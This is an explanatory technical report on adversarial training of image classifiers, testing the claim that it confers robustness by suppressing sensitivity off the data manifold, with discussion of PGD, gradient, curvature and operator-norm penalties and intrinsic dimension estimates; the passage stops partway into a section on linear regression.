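# Does adversarial training make models robust by fitting them to the geometry of the data?

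## What are adversarial training and the data manifold, and what is being claimed?

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a model until it does well on a set of examples. Adversarial training first alters each example, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the model's error, and then adjusts the model to do well on the altered version. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, which are usually neural networks that take an image's pixel values and return a label.

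There is better evidence that adversarial training works than there is for why it works. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and ordinary training leaves a classifier's behaviour outside that part largely undetermined. One possible explanation is that adversarial training removes the classifier's sensitivity to changes that move an image outside that part, and so fits the classifier to the shape of the data.

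### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the shortest change r that makes the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. For every network and image they tried, they found such a change that was hard or impossible to see.

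Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the most familiar example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labels "panda" and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The changed image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon".

Random changes of this size have almost no effect. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until the digits were barely readable, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations chosen to fool the classifier, with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread, reduced its accuracy to zero. Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. Goodfellow and colleagues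 point out that moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves further. When the pixels move in random directions instead, their effects on the sum mostly cancel.

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the perturbation an attacker may use, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change a little, while an ℓ2 budget also permits a large change to a few pixels. The same value of ε therefore allows different perturbations under the two norms. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs with 3,072 values each, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 8/255 × √3072, or about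 1.74.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack and budget. Some budgets are too large to be meaningful. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each one by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on an input x with correct label y. Training then seeks

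min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack: the worst perturbation within budget for the present network. The outer minimum is the training. If the value reached is close to zero, no allowed perturbation fools the network on typical data.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it. Despite the name, the attack moves up the gradient to increase the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

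1. Start at a random point within ε of the image x.
2. Compute the input gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, ignoring how steep the rise is.
4. Clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keep all pixels in the legal range. This is the "projection".
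5. Repeat from the new point, then hand the final image to the training step.

For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation that is longer than the budget. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 pixel scale) on CIFAR-10. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the permitted region from the original image.

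PGD may miss the true maximum, so robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower. Experiments suggest that PGD usually comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the points it reached lay far apart. For the outer step, they compute the gradient with respect to θ at the perturbed image and update the network as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice.

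Their MNIST network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. An ordinarily trained network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

### The data manifold and its tangent space

A 28 × 28 image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines a d-dimensional manifold as a smooth object that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space close to any of its points. The number d is the intrinsic dimension, and the number of coordinates in the surrounding space, D, is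 the ambient dimension.

The hypothesis is an idealisation. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls it controversial for natural images but gives two reasons to think it is roughly right. Randomly drawn pixels almost never form a picture, and every picture has close neighbours that differ from it slightly, for example in contrast or brightness.

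At each point the manifold has a tangent space, the flat d-dimensional space that touches the manifold there and best approximates it. For a handwritten 5, slanting the digit slightly or thickening its stroke changes the pixels in a tangent direction, but speckling the empty background does not. The D − d directions at right angles to the tangent space make up the normal space.

Orthogonal projection divides any perturbation between the two. Take d perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space and make them the columns of a matrix M. Then P = MMᵀ is the projection onto the tangent space, and

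δ = Pδ + (I − P)δ,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the on-manifold part of δ and the second the off-manifold part. Their squared ℓ2 lengths add up to that of δ, so it makes sense to speak of the share of a perturbation that lies on the manifold. (No such sum holds for the ℓ∞ norm.) A direction drawn at random has an expected on-manifold share of d/D. Any measured share needs comparing with that baseline.

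*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) shows a picture of each kind of attack. Both attacks change an MNIST image of a 5 so that the network classifies it as a 3. The on-manifold attack changes the digit in a way that could also mislead a person. The off-manifold attack makes faint changes to the background, and a person still reads a 5.

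Throughout this report, the label "on-manifold" is only approximate when the perturbation budget is large. A tangent space approximates a curved manifold only locally, so a long enough step along the tangent space leaves the manifold.

### How many dimensions do image datasets have?

Haldar and colleagues applied three estimators to the two datasets.

| Estimator | What it uses | MNIST (784 pixels) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) |
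|---|---|---|---|
| Local principal component analysis (PCA) | Number of directions with substantial variance among neighbouring images | 38 | 9 |
| Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours | Rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | Ratio of the distances to the two closest images | 14.9 | 31.7 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about three, and local PCA gives the highest figure for MNIST but the lowest for CIFAR-10. They differ partly because each method depends on a choice. Local PCA counts only directions whose variance exceeds a threshold, typically 5% of the largest variance. In photographs, a few directions such as overall brightness probably have so much variance that most others fall below this threshold, which lowers the estimate. Curvature can make a linear method's estimate too high. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your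 diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, ran a linear estimator on a one-dimensional curve winding through 100 dimensions and got an estimate of 98.

Neighbour-based methods give different estimates of dimension depending on how many neighbours they use. Pope and colleagues got 7 for MNIST with three neighbours and 13 with twenty; for CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 13 to 26. These methods also underestimate the dimension when it is high, because a fixed number of samples becomes too sparse. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested maximum likelihood on 500 points from a 20-dimensional sphere and got 13.5. Noise raises the estimates, and more data does not fix this. Differences in contrast between images also affect the estimates. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, built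 70-dimensional data whose points varied in amplitude. A standard estimator returned 22.8 for these data, and 71.9 once the amplitude differences were removed.

The true dimension of real image data is unknown, so Pope and colleagues validated their estimator on synthetic dog pictures from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten. This supports the estimator at low dimensions but leaves open whether real photographs have far more dimensions. Newer methods based on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, suggest that they might. Close to the data, these models' corrections point almost straight back at the manifold, so counting the directions in which they point gives the dimension of the normal space, and hence of the manifold. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this approach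 yields 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9 on MNIST. The difference between digits also suggests that the data lie on several manifolds of different dimension rather than one.

On any of these estimates, most directions around an MNIST image lead off the manifold. The proportion is four fifths if the manifold has 152 dimensions, and above 95% at the lower estimates. But tests of the geometric explanation need the tangent directions as well as their number, and noise, curvature and thresholds also make those directions difficult to estimate.

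### Regularisers, and what manifold regularisation penalises

A regulariser is a term or procedure that makes training favour some models that fit the data over others. Weight decay, for example, adds the sum of squared parameters to the loss, so if two models fit the data equally well, the one with smaller parameters has the lower loss.

Mikhail Belkin, Partha Niyogi and Vikas Sindhwani introduced manifold regularisation in 2006 for problems with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Besides a conventional penalty on the overall complexity of the function f, their objective contains a penalty on how fast f changes along the data. In one common form this is the average over the data of

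‖P∇f(x)‖²,

the squared length of the on-manifold part of the input gradient. Since the manifold is unknown, the method links nearby data points in a graph and penalises differences in f between linked points. The underlying assumption is that points close together on the manifold usually share a label. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, pursue smoothness along the data by another route: they project random noise onto the tangent space before adding it to the training inputs.

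The penalty in classical manifold regularisation makes a model change slowly *along* the manifold and does not restrict (I − P)∇f, the off-manifold part of the gradient. The geometric explanation of adversarial training is that it instead suppresses the off-manifold part, leaving relatively more of the gradient along the data, where the classes differ. Adversarial training can therefore be called "a form of manifold regularisation" only in the broad sense of regularisation that depends on the manifold.

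### Three separate claims

The geometric explanation bundles three claims together. Each one needs the claim before it, and none of them follows from the claim before it.

The weakest claim is that adversarial training regularises. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "an effective regularizer" in 2014. If this is right, adversarially trained models should share some identifiable property, such as small input gradients, and penalising models that lack it should reproduce much of the effect. It would count against the claim if the trained networks shared no such property, or if every explicit penalty gave much less robustness than PGD training at the same perturbation budget. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on the network's response along a small set of directions. This matches the robustness of 3-step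 PGD training up to a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.02, and of 40-step training up to 0.012. PGD training gives more robustness beyond those budgets, so this penalty, at least, reproduces the effect of adversarial training only at small budgets.

A stronger claim is that the regularisation follows the data's geometry, meaning that training reduces off-manifold sensitivity more than on-manifold sensitivity. This needs an argument, because the min-max objective contains no term for the manifold and an ℓ2 ball extends equally far in every direction. The claim can be tested by measuring the share of the input gradient that lies in the tangent space before and after adversarial training. If all parts of the gradient shrink by the same factor, the share doesn't change and the claim fails, even though the network has been regularised. A rise in the share would be better evidence on data with a known manifold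 than on photographs, where the manifold has to be estimated.

The causal claim is that robustness improves *because* the model comes to follow the data in this way. Haldar and colleagues sketch a version of it, treating adversarial training as ordinary training on an enlarged dataset made of the balls of radius ε around the original points. Those balls extend in all D directions, so the enlarged dataset has training examples in every off-manifold direction. They offer this as a motivation and do not prove it. A correlation between gradient alignment and robust accuracy would not establish the claim either, since a network with smaller gradients overall may be more robust for that reason alone. Interventions are more informative. The causal claim would be doubtful if researchers removed off-manifold sensitivity by some other means and robust accuracy did not rise, or if they obtained the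 same robustness with no change in alignment. Researchers are already designing methods around the idea, although the claim is unsettled. For example, *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds to PGD a penalty for moving an image's internal features away from the manifold of its class.

### Two meanings of "geometry"

Writers on adversarial training use "geometry" for the shape of the data and also for the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier switches from one label to another. The manifold is a property of the dataset and stays the same whatever model one trains. The boundary belongs to the model. Mądry and colleagues have the boundary in mind when they illustrate why robust classification is harder: a straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the small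 squares that represent their ℓ∞ budgets, so that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) belongs to a mathematical literature on the boundary in this sense. (A further usage concerns the arrangement of a network's internal representations. Ismalej and Cloninger (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the stability of those representations and robust accuracy can rank the same defences in opposite orders.)

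The two meanings are mathematically linked. At any point on a smooth boundary, the gradient of the classifier's score is perpendicular to the boundary. If that gradient lies in the tangent space of the data manifold, the boundary crosses the manifold at a right angle, and small steps off the manifold run parallel to the boundary instead of across it.

Even when the gradient is aligned with the data, the boundary can be in the wrong place. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane, with one class to the left of zero and the other to the right. A vertical boundary at 3 has a gradient that points along the data, but it mislabels every point between 0 and 3. A boundary through zero that slants almost to the horizontal labels every data point correctly, but a tiny vertical nudge moves most of them across it.

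## In what sense is adversarial training a form of regularisation?

For a linear classifier, adversarial training is exactly ordinary training with a norm of the weights subtracted from every example's margin. For a neural network, this is approximately true with the input gradient in place of the weights. The approximation is good when the perturbation budget is small and the loss is nearly linear over that distance.

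### The exact result for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier computes a score wᵀx + b and predicts the label +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. If y is the correct label, the margin y(wᵀx + b) is positive when the prediction is right, and the usual losses fall as the margin grows. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y wᵀδ, so the worst perturbation makes this term as negative as the budget allows. The limit depends on the dual norm of w,

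‖w‖\* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of wᵀδ.

A perturbation of size at most ε can raise or lower wᵀx by up to ε‖w‖\*. The worst perturbation therefore lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖\*, regardless of the image or its label.

The best attack lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which depends on the norm that limits the attack. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack points directly against the weights, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack moves every input coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, and the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights. For w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, an ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by 0.5 and an ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 0.7.

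Now let g be the loss as a function of the margin. Since g falls as the margin grows, the adversarial loss is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(y(wᵀ(x + δ) + b)) = g(y(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖\*).

The inner maximum is gone, so training becomes a single minimisation. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for convex losses and any norm. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect of adversarial perturbations on real images, using a logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

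The attacker's norm alone determines which weights the formula penalises heavily, and the data manifold does not appear in the formula. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for attack budgets that are larger in some directions than in others. The penalty is then greater for weights in the directions with larger budgets.

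### How this differs from adding a norm penalty

Weight decay adds a norm of the weights to the loss, whereas adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss function, where its effect depends on the example. For the logistic loss, g(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a small increase in ε‖w‖\* raises an example's loss by 1/(1 + eᵐ) times as much, where m is the margin after the attack. This factor is one half at m = 0 and about 0.007 at m = 5, so an example that the model classifies confidently even under attack has almost no effect on the weights.

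Goodfellow and colleagues described this difference in 2014. Ordinary ℓ1 weight decay keeps pushing the weights down however large the margins are, while the adversarial penalty can disappear once the margins are large enough. If the model is too simple to fit the data well, the margins stay small, the penalty remains, and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a large practical difference between adversarial training and ℓ1 weight decay for maxout networks, a type of neural network, on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. With ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no regularising benefit.

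In special cases the two objectives do coincide. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is a straight line for margins below 1. If every training example stays on that line, subtracting ε‖w‖\* from the margin is the same as adding it to the loss. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) cites a 2009 proof that the robust and regularised hinge-loss problems are equivalent, given conditions on how separable the data are and on the allowed perturbations. (When the loss simply counts mistakes, mathematicians write the extra cost as a kind of perimeter of the regions that the classifier assigns to each class.)

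Regression, where the target is a number, shows another difference. The adversarial squared error of a linear model with weights β is

(|y − xᵀβ| + ε‖β‖\*)².

In linear regression, adversarial training closely resembles two standard methods, lasso and ridge regression. Lasso adds a multiple of the ℓ1 norm of the weights to the squared error, and ridge regression adds a multiple of their squared ℓ2 norm. Ribeiro and colleagues applied both methods and adversarial training to records of 442 diabetes patients. As they varied the strength of the regularisation, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of lasso.

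Adversarial training stops resembling ridge and lasso when the model has more weights than data points, so that many choices of weights fit the data perfectly. For every ε below a threshold, adversarial training then gives the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Ridge and lasso reach such a fit only in the limit, as their penalty shrinks to zero.

In linear regression, adversarial training can switch abruptly from fitting the data exactly to setting all the weights to zero, as an example with one data point shows. Let x have length 1 and let the target be 1. The best weights are some multiple a of x, and the ℓ2 adversarial error is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². Between a = 0 and a = 1, the term in brackets is 1 − a(1 − ε). If ε is below 1, this falls until a = 1, so the model fits the point exactly. If ε is above 1, the best choice is a = 0, so all the weights are zero. Ridge regression with penalty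 λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly as λ grows. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same abrupt switch in simulations with 60 data points and 200 inputs.

Adversarial training of a linear model is a regulariser in the full sense because it selects among models that fit the training data equally well. But in general, no fixed penalty added to the loss reproduces it.

### The gradient penalty for neural networks

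A network's loss L is not a simple function of a weighted sum of pixels. Over a short enough distance, however, it is close to a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ,

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The worst δ within the budget is then the same calculation as before, with ∇ₓL in place of w, which gives

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖\*.

Adversarial training approximately penalises the ℓ2 norm of the loss's input gradient for ℓ2 attacks, and the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. This penalty is added to the loss, but it shrinks on examples the model classifies confidently because the gradient is smaller there.

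Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derive this result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They point out that the ℓ2 version is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalise. They also refine the estimate that an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Layers with more inputs normally start with smaller weights, so in an untrained network the effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels.

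To first order, the effects of random noise cancel here as they do in a weighted sum of pixels, so training on noise should give little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel during training. The network trained this way misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network with no defence and 17.9% for one trained adversarially.

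If the approximation is right, adversarially trained networks should have small input gradients, and penalising the gradient directly should make a network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested both predictions in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, using ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For Swin-B, an image transformer, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. For ResNet-50, an older design, the figures were 3,013 and 57.

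They then trained a Swin transformer with the gradient penalty, using only unaltered images. The table shows its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training method | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| 3-step PGD, trained at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

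At 4/255 the penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with a little over 60% of the computation. The gap in accuracy widens as the perturbation budget grows, as expected of a first-order approximation. The near-tie at 1/255 may overstate how well the penalty compares, since a network adversarially trained for that smaller budget might have done better.

Earlier studies had found gradient penalties much less effective than this on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the difference to the activation function, the nonlinear step between a network's layers. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so it has a kink. A ReLU network's gradient therefore jumps as the input changes, which probably makes a penalty on it hard to optimise. When they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which are similar but smooth, the gradient penalty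 gave almost the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training. With ReLUs, the same penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robustness.

### When the loss curves

The next term in the approximation is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends in different directions. For an ℓ2 attack, the gradient contributes at most ε‖∇ₓL‖ to the loss and the curvature at most ½ε²ν, where ν is the largest eigenvalue. The second bound is larger when ε exceeds 2‖∇ₓL‖/ν. The gradient penalty can therefore be a poor estimate of how much an attack raises the loss when ε is large or the curvature is strong. A network may have a tiny gradient at every training image while its loss rises steeply a short distance away.

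We can test how good the straight-line approximation is by comparing a one-step attack, which uses only the gradient at the original image, with PGD, which recomputes the gradient as it moves. If the loss were straight, the extra steps would not make the attack stronger. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. An ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After it was fine-tuned on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under PGD.

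So the gradient approximation is badly wrong for ordinary networks at this budget, but adversarial training makes it much more accurate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the Hessian's eigenvalues directly and found that they also fell sharply after adversarial fine-tuning.

Adversarially trained networks have losses that are both more linear and less steep near the data. The added linearity seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, but their argument concerns steepness, and a linear function can be steep or shallow.

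Curvature matters in its own right because it brings the decision boundary closer. Suppose the loss at an image must rise by c before the network misclassifies it. If the loss is quadratic, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that achieves this has length at least

(‖∇ₓL‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖∇ₓL‖²) − 1).

With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, this guaranteed distance approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches zero, but is only 0.5 when ν = 4. Two images with the same loss and gradient can therefore differ in how easy they are to attack.

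The researchers turned this into a training method called CURE, for curvature regularisation. CURE takes a short step of length h from each image, in the direction z given by the signs of the gradient, and adds to the loss a multiple of

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖².

This term is small when the gradient hardly changes over the step. Measuring the change along just one direction is useful because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is greatest. The cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

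They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3% robust accuracy with CURE, against 43.7% with adversarial training. The larger WideResNet reached 41.4%, against 45.8%. Without either method, both networks scored 0.0%. Clean accuracy with CURE was slightly higher than with adversarial training for the ResNet (81.2% against 79.4%) and lower for the WideResNet (83.1% against 87.3%).

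CURE therefore recovered 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy. Some defences only appear to work because they make gradients useless to the attacker, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no gradients. The WideResNet's accuracy under this attack was 44.5%, so the attack was no stronger than PGD. They concluded that lower curvature causes the robustness and is not merely a by-product of adversarial training. The experiment supports this only in part, because CURE also lets the network change the size of its gradients.

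### The operator-norm result

The gradient penalty concerns a single number, the loss. A classifier has one output score, or logit, for each class, and the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix that records how every logit changes with every pixel. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that a version of PGD training penalises the operator norm of this matrix,

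‖J(x)‖ₚ,q = max over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖J(x)v‖q.

This is the largest change in the logits, measured in the ℓq norm, that a perturbation of unit ℓp length can cause if the network is linear. When p = q = 2, it is the largest singular value of J(x), and the v that attains it is the dominant singular vector.

The proof compares PGD with the power method, a standard algorithm for finding that vector. The power method starts from a random v, multiplies it by J to see how the outputs change, multiplies the result by Jᵀ to get back to input space, rescales it to unit length and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the directions that J stretches most. Each PGD step does much the same, with a forward pass through the network in place of J, a backward pass in place of Jᵀ and the projection in place of the rescaling.

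The two procedures are identical under the following conditions:

- The network uses ReLUs, and the whole ball of radius ε around the image lies in one region where the network is exactly linear.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each projection depends only on the latest gradient.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the logits of the clean and perturbed images, where standard PGD training maximises the cross-entropy loss.
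- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.

The training objective also adds a multiple of that distance to the ordinary loss on the clean image, instead of taking the usual min-max form. Under these conditions, the added term equals ε‖J(x)‖ₚ,q times a constant.

Real adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly, so Roth and colleagues tested the correspondence on CIFAR-10. They trained one seven-layer network with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.75, and another with an explicit penalty on the largest singular value of J(x). They tuned the penalty so that the second network's clean accuracy roughly matched the first's (84.6% and 83.6%, against 93.5% for ordinary training). The two networks were equally robust across a range of attack sizes, and the result was the same for a WideResNet. Both methods also made the Jacobian nearly constant for perturbations within the training budget, so the trained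 networks approximately satisfied the theorem's linearity assumption.

Roth and colleagues argued that their result explains why gradient penalties fail against multi-step attacks. A gradient penalty corresponds to a single backward pass, which generally does not find the dominant singular vector. The ImageNet results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues weaken this argument. With smooth activations, a single gradient per image was enough to achieve most of the robustness, so the kinks in ReLU networks probably caused much of the earlier failure.

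### What "data-dependent" means

Roth and colleagues call their penalty data-dependent because it evaluates the Jacobian at the training images. The usual alternative multiplies the largest singular values of the network's weight matrices. This product is an upper bound on the network's sensitivity at every possible input, including in regions that contain no images, and it is often a large overestimate. In Roth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a global penalty of this kind reduced clean accuracy to 81.5% and gave little robustness.

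Roth and colleagues also found that adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty both enlarged the network's linear regions around test images, but had no effect around points drawn uniformly at random from pixel space. They describe this as regularisation that acts primarily "on the data manifold".

That phrase describes where the penalty acts, but the geometric explanation is about directions. The operator norm takes its maximum over every v in pixel space, so a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking its whole Jacobian evenly, without changing the on-manifold share of its gradients. The penalty falls most heavily on the directions in which the network is most sensitive, and whether those directions are off-manifold is an empirical question.

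An effect at the training images doesn't guarantee the same effect at new ones either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a large difference between the sizes of networks' gradients on training and test images. But Roth and colleagues found much lower singular values on test images after adversarial training.

### Penalising a few computed directions

If a network is dangerously sensitive in only a few directions, a regulariser might need to deal only with those. Tiana Johnson and Donsub Rim tested this idea in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026). For a given image, they rewrite each ReLU layer as the identity matrix minus a rank-one matrix, which responds to a single direction. Multiplying out the layers gives a fixed linear part plus a correction that depends on the image and involves at most one direction per ReLU layer. For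 their MNIST network, the correction involved seven directions in a 784-dimensional space.

These directions do matter for attacks. AutoAttack fooled an undefended network on 28.01% of test images at one perturbation budget. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions instead lowered it only to 25.42%.

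Their training method works on the output side of the same correction. It subtracts each ReLU layer's input from its output and passes the difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs switched off. The result is a vector of changes to the logits. The method multiplies this vector by a random number between −1 and 1 and adds it to the logits. The penalty is high if this moves the prediction away from the one for the clean image. The method never computes an input gradient or builds an adversarial image, and it takes 12.7 seconds per epoch, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD training.

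The ℓ2 budgets below are fractions of the image's ℓ2 length, which averages about 9.2. Johnson and Rim trained all three defended networks for an ℓ2 budget of 0.075.

| Attack budget | No defence | Computed directions | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| ℓ2, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
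| ℓ∞, 0.050 | 90.32% | 95.46% | 97.34% | 97.44% |
| ℓ∞, 0.100 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |
| ℓ∞, 0.150 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

The penalty matches 40-step training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.012, but this is weak evidence because even the undefended network loses only 0.38 percentage points there. The larger budgets are more informative. At 0.075 the penalty provides about four fifths of the improvement from 40-step training, and at 0.150 it provides a little under three quarters.

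The gap reaches 35 points under the largest ℓ∞ attack. No network in the comparison trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so this does not show that the method is inherently unsuited to them. These attacks are also much larger in ℓ2 norm than the perturbations used in training. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.150 on a 784-pixel image permits an ℓ2 length of up to 4.2, while the training budget was about 0.7. Perturbations that long cross into regions where different ReLUs are active, and the directions computed at the original image no longer describe the network well.

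### How far the claim holds

Good evidence supports the claim that adversarial training regularises. Adversarially trained networks share measurable properties, and penalising those properties directly gives most of the same robustness at commonly used budgets. The penalties still fell short by 4.5 points on ImageNet and by between 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10, and the gap tends to grow with the budget. PGD follows the curve of the loss, while each penalty relies on a local description of the network that becomes less accurate with distance. Adversarial training is therefore best understood as a regulariser whose strength varies with the example and the budget, and which simple penalties approximate closely only near the data.

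These results do not directly support the stronger claim that this regularisation follows the geometry of the data, because none of the penalties refers to the tangent space. If adversarial training still removes mostly off-manifold sensitivity, the cause must be that the ordinary loss constrains the network differently along the manifold than away from it.

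## Why does ordinary training leave models fragile off the data manifold?

Data on a manifold carry no information about how a model should behave off it. In the simplest models, the weights for off-manifold directions keep their random starting values. These weights have no effect on real data, so they don't change clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them by moving inputs off the manifold.

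### Weights that receive no training

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, show the mechanism in linear regression. Split each input into a part x along the data subspace and a part y at right angles to it, so that the model is

f(x, y) = w_xᵀx + w_yᵀy.

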